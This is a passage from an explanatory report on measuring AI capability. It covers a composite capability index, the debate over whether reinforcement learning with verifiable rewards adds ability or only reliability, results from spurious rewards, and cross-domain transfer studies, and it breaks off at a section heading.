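In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. In the October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A 14-point rise, from 140 to 154, would take a model's expected score from 39% to 67% on WeirdML and from 25% to 86% on ARC-AGI, so the same progress looks about twice as large on ARC-AGI. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. That is faster than 14 points a year, but one model is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

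Small differences between the leaders are less reliable. Lee originally gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points less than the November figure. Scores can shift when new results arrive or when Epoch AI changes its method, as it did that autumn. The new method estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

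Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering. In Lee's comparison, Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and scored 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The smaller component had shown the same division a year earlier with older models. Ho and colleagues found it too, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better.

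### Why a common factor need not be a common ability

Release dates alone could produce the correlations in the three-benchmark example. Suppose developers improve their models at mathematics and law every year, using separate training data for each, so that each score correlates with the release date at 0.9. If nothing else connects the two subjects, their scores will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The general factor would be large even though improvements in mathematics never helped with law. Larger models and broader training budgets can have the same effect.

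Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Claude models are strong at agentic work and relatively weak at mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic's focus on coding agents apparently did not produce equal gains in mathematics. Controlled training experiments would give stronger evidence.

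These studies also provide less evidence than their model counts suggest. Many of the models are closely related, such as different sizes of one model or versions fine-tuned from the same model. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and kept only 591, mainly to remove redundant models. Kearns's 4,395 models come from a later version of that leaderboard without a similar reduction, so calculations that treat them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Developers may also hold back models that do badly in internal tests, which would make the released models unrepresentative.

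The choice of benchmarks can also inflate a general factor. If nine mathematics benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.8 and a law benchmark was unrelated to them, the largest principal component would account for (1 + 8 × 0.8)/10, or 74%, of the variance, even though the benchmarks measured two independent abilities. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found can't have arisen in quite this way, because none of their ten benchmarks had a loading near zero. But their benchmarks may leave out abilities that would not fit the pattern. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the index.

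A better test is to use tasks unlike those in most benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three psychological tests, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test taker finds the missing figure in a visual pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be 0.6, so more models would have to be tested to show that this version measures a separate ability.

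Training can also make a model depart from the common pattern. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. If a developer trains heavily for popular benchmarks, the index will overestimate the model's ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more.

A broad index is still harder to distort than a single benchmark. The ECI places DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149, close to GPT-5 at 150 and well below Claude Opus 4.6 at 155. This agrees with CAISI's wider set of tests, whereas DeepSeek's model and Opus nearly tie on GPQA Diamond.

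### Predicting a benchmark that a model has not run

Prediction doesn't depend on what causes the correlation, as long as the new model resembles those in the data. Suppose models' scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. Without other information, a prediction will typically be off by about 15 points. Knowing the model's score on one other benchmark, with a correlation of 0.8, reduces the typical error to

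15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 points.

With nine such benchmarks, all correlating at 0.8, the error falls to about 7 points. Adding more benchmarks barely reduces it further, because 20% of the variance is specific to the new benchmark and can't be predicted from other scores.

Ho and colleagues tried a prediction of this kind with time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between their capability estimate and time horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The estimate explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The test models came from the same period as the others, so this is good evidence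 about similar models but weaker evidence about future ones.

The choice of standard benchmarks also seems to have little effect on the overall ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks and found that it correlated with the ECI at 0.95 across 118 model versions. This agreement does not show that either set predicts how well models do paid work.

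Predictions are least useful for choosing between models of similar overall capability, because these models differ mostly in their individual strengths. Grok 4 scores 147 on the ECI and Grok 4 Fast scores 145, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, but they are 43 points apart on the FACTS memory test. Someone choosing between them for factual recall would have had to run that test, or a very similar one, to find the difference.

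## Does training with checkable rewards add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

RLVR usually raises pass@1, a model's success rate on a single attempt. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give both the trained model and the base model (the same model before RLVR) many attempts at each problem.

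Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts, and the trained model solves it in 80. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but given 100 attempts, both models will almost certainly solve the problem at least once. The last row adds a much harder problem for comparison.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 (trained model) | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
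| 5 in 100 (base model) | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 (base model, harder problem) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If training also raised the success rate on the harder problem to 80 in 100, solving it would almost certainly count as a new ability in a test with 100 attempts, but not in one with 100,000. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no correct answer is strictly impossible, and an ability can only be new within a given number of attempts.

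### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks that included GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

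In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Results were similar across six RLVR algorithms, and on coding problems and mathematics problems with images.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did add ability. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. The 7B network could therefore gain ability that RLVR had not added.

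Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve. Their scores support a narrower claim, that the trained models solved fewer distinct problems than the base models within these budgets. The researchers also found that the base model was already likely to write solutions like the trained model's, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

### Lucky answers

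Pass@k at large *k* is a poor measure of reasoning if a model can guess the answer. On AIME, a program that picked one of the 1,000 possible answers at random each time would have a pass@1024 of about 64%.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the base model's reasoning by hand. The model solved 25 GSM8K problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five of the six clear cases. So luck doesn't explain most of the rare successes they read, though they read few from AIME, where guessing matters most.

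In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and applied the usual pass@k formula. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR version on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning was also checked. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that contest took place after the base model's release.

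The lead was less clear on MATH-500 and on a 2023 contest that the base model could solve in a few tries. There was no improvement on Minerva. Many of its problems are from physics and have free-form answers, whereas the training used only math problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. The trained model scored well even when a solution counted only if the judge approved it every time. But if the judge is more likely to approve solutions that spell out every step, that may give the trained model an advantage.

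Coding benchmarks avoid most lucky answers, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models on coding benchmarks too, although Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench. So lucky answers explain much of the AIME result, but they probably don't fully explain why base models catch up.

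Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve reasoning that the verifier doesn't check. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of attempts at a problem and makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose half the attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and half use flawed reasoning, which does so 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and flawed ones 0.35 below, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. However, it also rewards flawed attempts that reach the right answer. In the team's training run, many right answers to easy problems still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

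### Longer training

With ProRL, a training method published in 2025, Nvidia researchers tested the idea that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on several kinds of task, and took steps to keep its answers varied. They argued that this extended the range of problems the model could solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared the second version of the ProRL model with its base model on 3,404 questions. They gave each model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark.

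| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| both models | 2,388 |
| ProRL only | 48 |
| the base model only | 175 |
| neither | 793 |

ProRL solved some problems that the base model did not, mostly outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring the points of a graph, an earlier version of ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. But the second version lost between three and four problems for every one it gained.

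Most of the improvement was in reliability. On another set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved 100% when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

The AIME 2024 comparison at 8,192 attempts per problem is close to meaningless, because random guessing would score over 99.9% with that many attempts. The base model reached 93.3% and ProRL 83.3%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that rare false passes can affect results when models get so many attempts.

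*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. In a 300-step run by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the widening didn't appear. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% on OlympiadBench. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, it rose slightly partway through but ended lower than it began. A longer run might have reversed the decline, but more training is not enough by itself to widen the range.

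### Why the range narrows, and how to prevent it

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. An RLVR run typically samples eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1 in 8, so pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. It also makes the model favour a smaller set of approaches, so the model can lose rare successes on other problems.

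A remedy tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave most of the training weight to problems the model rarely or never solved.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR (GRPO) | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| RLVR weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

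This is good evidence that the narrowing can be avoided with a small drop in pass@1. The evidence that RLVR lets a model solve new problems is weaker. The gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, and at 256 attempts the weighted version only matched the base model on OlympiadBench and Minerva.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that ordinary RLVR training produced solutions to some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some of these gains are due to chance. If the base model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so another 256 attempts by the same model would solve about 40% of such problems that it had missed. Published totals also don't show which problems the model gained or lost through training, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the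 base model solved and the trained model did not.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better reliability can itself create new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 37% of the time, even if it has learned no new kind of step. On this view, training can do both, because making a model more reliable at single steps can give it the ability to solve whole problems that it almost never solved before.

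The dispute isn't settled. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RLVR mostly makes the base model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may add new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to the sceptics' view, concluding that training changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

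### Gains from random rewards

If models learn from RLVR because the feedback is correct, they should learn nothing from meaningless feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct answers with progressively worse signals. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
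| the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| the base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a random coin toss | 21.4 points |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), usually improved little or got worse with the meaningless rewards. Even for Qwen, the effect was much smaller on AIME 2025, where only correct rewards had a clear advantage and the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

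Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly true:

- **A useful habit.** Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output without running it. These answers were more often right. With random rewards the share rose above 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.
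- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, often to 20% either way. A token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already prefers. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the steady gain disappeared, although some runs still rose or fell by chance.
- **Contamination.** Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500, so any training that unsettled the model might have helped it recall answers. Gupta and Joshi note that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark.
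- **Model strength.** According to Gupta and Joshi, another study argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has a related account, based on OLMo 2, in which random updates can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already draws out.

The score measured before training may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who had tested Qwen's memory of MATH-500, found that the meaningless rewards barely helped the version already trained to follow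 instructions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box and measured 64.5% for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 15 points above the score in *Spurious Rewards*.

Much of the 29.1-point gain may therefore reflect a poor starting prompt and a habit that was easy to strengthen. Correct rewards may still have taught the model something. With correct rewards, Shao and colleagues found that the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. A newer model also improved in more than formatting. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. Its reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while its formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

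A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen can't tell whether the reward carried useful information. A run with random rewards would be a good control, and so would a second model family. The evidence in the pass@k dispute has the same weakness, since most of it also comes from Qwen models. One exception is a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested with 256 attempts per problem. It gained 83 mathematics problems and lost 104, so losses outweighed gains by much less than with ProRL.

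### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments used models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters and mostly problems that can be answered in a single reply. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would let a model exceed its base model's abilities, and suggest that training on multi-step tasks with tools might do so. Frontier models are trained on a far larger scale and work as agents, so the small-model results do not establish a limit for them.

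Frontier models have since solved several of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which neither luck nor memorised solutions can explain. But these results don't show how much RLVR contributed, because the systems also relied on their original training on text, a harness and a large budget. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model thousands of attempts at the same formal problems. The proof checker would rule out lucky answers, which are a concern with AIME, but thousands of attempts still couldn't distinguish a base model that succeeds once in a billion attempts from one that never could.

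## Does training on checkable tasks improve other abilities?

Training a model on mathematics usually raises its mathematics scores, but it may or may not improve its code, medical answers or conversation. Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of the mathematics training, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. Controlled experiments change one part of a model's training and keep the rest the same. Most use small open models, because training them several times takes relatively little compute.

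### Early experiments with code

Some earlier experiments tested whether learning to program makes a model better at other things. For *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained 374-million-parameter models from scratch on mixtures with different shares of code. They trained new models because comparing Meta's Llama 2 with Code Llama wouldn't separate the effect of code from the effect of more data. Meta had made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. In one series of the new models, code replaced ordinary text and the total amount of data stayed the same, while in the other, code was added to a fixed amount of text. More code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into a formal notation, but could make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

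In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) found broader benefits from training on code in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A model that began with equal parts code and text and then continued mainly on text scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language than a text-only model, and about 4% higher on factual knowledge. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. The same model scored 22% higher on factual knowledge than one whose data was half code throughout. Code therefore seems to help most when a model gets plenty of text afterwards.

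These models are tiny by current standards. Developers now routinely include code in pretraining data, and it made up 17% of Llama 3's, up from 4.5% of Llama 2's.

### Imitating solutions or earning rewards

The training method can matter as much as the subject. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate written solutions, usually from a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own correct answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared the two methods on the same 47,000 problems, all of them in mathematics. Both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The supervised version imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B.

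| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

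Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning gave almost the same result on AIME 2025, but only reinforcement learning also improved coding, and only supervised fine-tuning damaged the other skills. Some of that apparent damage may come from how the answers were formatted. HaluEval requires a choice between two verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped giving its verdict in a form that the harness can parse.

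Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method shifted the model's choice of words. When they asked for a resignation email to a boss, only 14 words or word fragments in the reinforcement learning version's reply had changed rank from the base model's preferences, compared with 158 in the supervised version's reply. Those 158 included six uses of "Wait", as the supervised version had learned to deliberate even when a request didn't need it. However, the supervised run used a learning rate 50 times higher, which could by itself move a model further from its starting point.

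To compare transfer across models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the old score. The reinforcement learning version gained 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% on the four mathematics benchmarks, an average of 176%. In the group that Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning", it gained 182% on CoQA, 1% on IFEval, 14% on HaluEval and 9% on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. Those four gains average 52%. The index is 100 × 52/176, or about 29.

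Most of that 29 comes from CoQA, where the score rose from a very low 10.0%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The index can also mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, because the index divides by that gain. A second supervised version imitated solutions the teacher had written without extended reasoning. Its average on the non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7% to 29.0%, a smaller loss than the first version's fall to 21.1%. But its index was much worse, at −250 compared with −41, because it had hardly improved at mathematics.

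Huan and colleagues found the same division when they evaluated more than 20 open models from other developers. Of the 15 models whose index they list, all nine that learned from written solutions had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. But seven of the nine started from models that could already follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models. These starting points could also affect the index, because a model that already answers properly has less to gain from further training and more to lose. The 14B experiment is better evidence because both versions started from the same base model.

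### Training on one subject at a time

Hu, Zhu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Breaking Barriers* (2025). They first compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own training domain, while one gained more than 24 points both inside and outside it.

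Those models had different developers, data and methods, so Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one domain, with the same algorithm and settings. The table shows the average change in points, calculated from the published scores with each benchmark weighted equally.

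| Trained on | Four mathematics benchmarks | Seven coding benchmarks | Five knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Mathematics training helped with code, but code training did not help with mathematics. Training on knowledge questions lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, although the model's rewards rose during training. Hu and colleagues suggest that tasks in law, finance and medicine differ too much for training on some to help with others.

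Results varied even among benchmarks that test the same kind of ability. The mathematics-trained model's knowledge losses were concentrated in FinBench, a finance test on which it fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its average on the other four knowledge benchmarks did not change. Code training raised the BigCodeBench score from 11.2% to 25.3% but lowered the HumanEval score from 65.2% to 53.0%. Gains from code training can therefore fail to carry over even from one set of Python problems to another.

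Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with another algorithm and another starting model, and the gain in mathematics was always about 5 points larger than the change elsewhere. Scores outside mathematics didn't always fall, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct they rose by 1.4 points. Longer training on the original model widened the gap. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

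Small changes in these results should be interpreted cautiously. The main mathematics-trained model scored 87.1% on MATH-500 after one pass through its data, but the checkpoint from the longer run scored 72.6% at the same point. Something other than the amount of training must have differed between the runs, and its effect was larger than most of the transfer effects in the study.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

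Mathematics training with a verifier differs from ordinary chat training in both the prompts and the reward. Comparing the two can't show which difference matters, so Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems from MATH, questions with known answers in several subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. For the first two types, the reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was not given the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer to check, so their reward could come only from the reward model.

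The researchers measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the trained model's replies to 805 requests with those of the older GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, adjusted for reply length. The AIME column shows the average score across the contests from 2024 to 2026.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval |
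|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | none | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| mathematics | verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| mathematics | reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| several subjects | verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| several subjects | reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| chat | reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

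Mathematics training with a verifier raised HumanEval scores by 24.4 points, although the training included almost no programming. It also raised AlpacaEval scores by 25.6 points but did not change the GPQA Diamond score. The GPQA result is imprecise because the test is small and two runs that differed only in random seed scored 4 points apart.

Training on chat prompts with a reward model produced nearly the same MATH-500 score as training with a verifier, even though only about 4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The gap was larger on AIME, which has harder problems. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore depended little on whether the training problems were mathematical or whether the answers were checked. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning.

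Conversational ability depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematical and 12.7 points when they covered several subjects. Correct replies to a mathematics problem differ little in quality. Training on more checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many questions with known answers, scored 30.3%.

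AlpacaEval favours chat training in one respect, because the test resembles the training reward. The reward model learned from human preferences between replies, and the judge model also chooses the better of two replies. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training still led mathematics training, by 21.9% to 8.9%, but the lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

A developer can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH-500, higher than with either kind of training alone, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval, though the combined run also had twice as much training.

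### How much of the gain is learning how to answer?

A base model may be able to write a correct program but surround it with text that the test harness can't run, or keep writing after the answer. If mathematics training teaches it to answer a request and then stop, its scores will rise on many tests even if it hasn't become better at programming or science.

Several results from Yin and colleagues suggest that learning the response format can change a model's benchmark score without a matching change in ability. After one pass through a set of mathematics problems, their model scored 7.3% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, far below the 58.5% it scored before training. After five passes, it scored 81.1%. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, stayed between 75% and 81% throughout. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics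 problems, and the researchers attribute the early scores mostly to learning the response format.

Mathematics training also raised the larger Qwen3-8B-Base from 32.9% to 87.2% on HumanEval, though its untrained score was well below the 4B model's. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, the untrained 8B model scored 9.8%. The same replies scored 43.1% after the researchers replaced the written codes for line breaks and tabs with real ones.

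Some of the gain in conversation may similarly come from the model finishing more of its replies. On Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests, 25.6% of the untrained 4B model's replies ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A judge would probably prefer a reply that ends, even if the model's reasoning hadn't improved.

This effect is much smaller when training starts from a model that already follows instructions. When Yin and colleagues applied the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HumanEval rose only from 54.9% to 56.7%, and AlpacaEval from 20.8% to 23.3%. But the Llama model also gained only 3.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 8.2 for the Qwen model. It may have had less improvement to transfer, so its smaller gains elsewhere don't prove that most of the Qwen model's gains came from the form of its answers.

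The researchers' analysis of individual errors covers only MATH-500, where formatting had caused few of the untrained model's mistakes. It can't be extended to HumanEval, which expects a complete program instead of an answer in a box, so it is unknown how much of the 24.4-point gain there reflects better programming. A low starting score can make training seem to have taught more than it did, as with the gains from random rewards. Showing the untrained model a few correctly formatted examples, or repairing the format of its replies before running the tests, would give a fairer starting score.

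### Transfer between coding tasks

Transfer would seem easier for coding agents. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this with Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that becomes a better programmer by training for SWE-bench should also do better on other work with Django's code.

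Shibaev and colleagues built three kinds of task from an old version of Django. The model had to write the body of a function from its description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a function that the researchers had deliberately broken. They checked the code with Django's own tests. They gave these tasks, and recent LiveCodeBench problems, to seven open models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench.

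All seven models had improved on SWE-bench Verified, by 13 to 33 points, but they did worse than their starting models in 18 of 28 comparisons on other tasks. Six improved at writing functions from descriptions, though usually by less than 4 points. Six got worse at completing functions and six at repairing code. The losses on repairs are surprising, since SWE-bench also involves fixing faulty code.

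Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the instructions, and one of them, SWE-agent-LM-7B, fell from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing functions. Without those two models, 11 of the 20 remaining results are losses, which doesn't clearly show harm or benefit. Each model had only one attempt at each of the 359 Django test items, so a change of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each Django task in turn. Every model improved at the task it was trained on, but in 13 of 18 comparisons it got worse at another task. After training on completion, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 60.2% to 74.7% on that task and fell from 47.4% to 24.5% on repairs.

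This is good evidence that a SWE-bench score can rise without a general improvement in coding, but weaker evidence about coding agents in normal use. The developers had trained the seven models to explore a repository with tools over many steps, while the Django tasks required a single reply without tools. The models may have gained real skills that were of little use in that setting.

Studies that both train and test models on agent tasks report more transfer. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 records of agents working in software repositories, then tested it on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model's average score rose from 47.0% to 50.0%, with gains of about 3 points in both harnesses tested, a small gain for a benchmark of this size. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to recover from mistakes at the command line and reports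 that the benefits carried over to three harnesses not used in training.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. The training included no software engineering, but the model then did better on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers suggest that long tasks of any kind teach an agent to keep track of its goals and of what it has already done. They compared records of the agent's work before and after training and found similar changes on office tasks and coding tasks, but they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

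*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and web research, found that training only on agent tasks made the model worse at interacting with its environment. Adding general instruction data gave better results on the agent tasks themselves, perhaps because an agent also has to follow instructions and constraints.

### Why the experiments disagree

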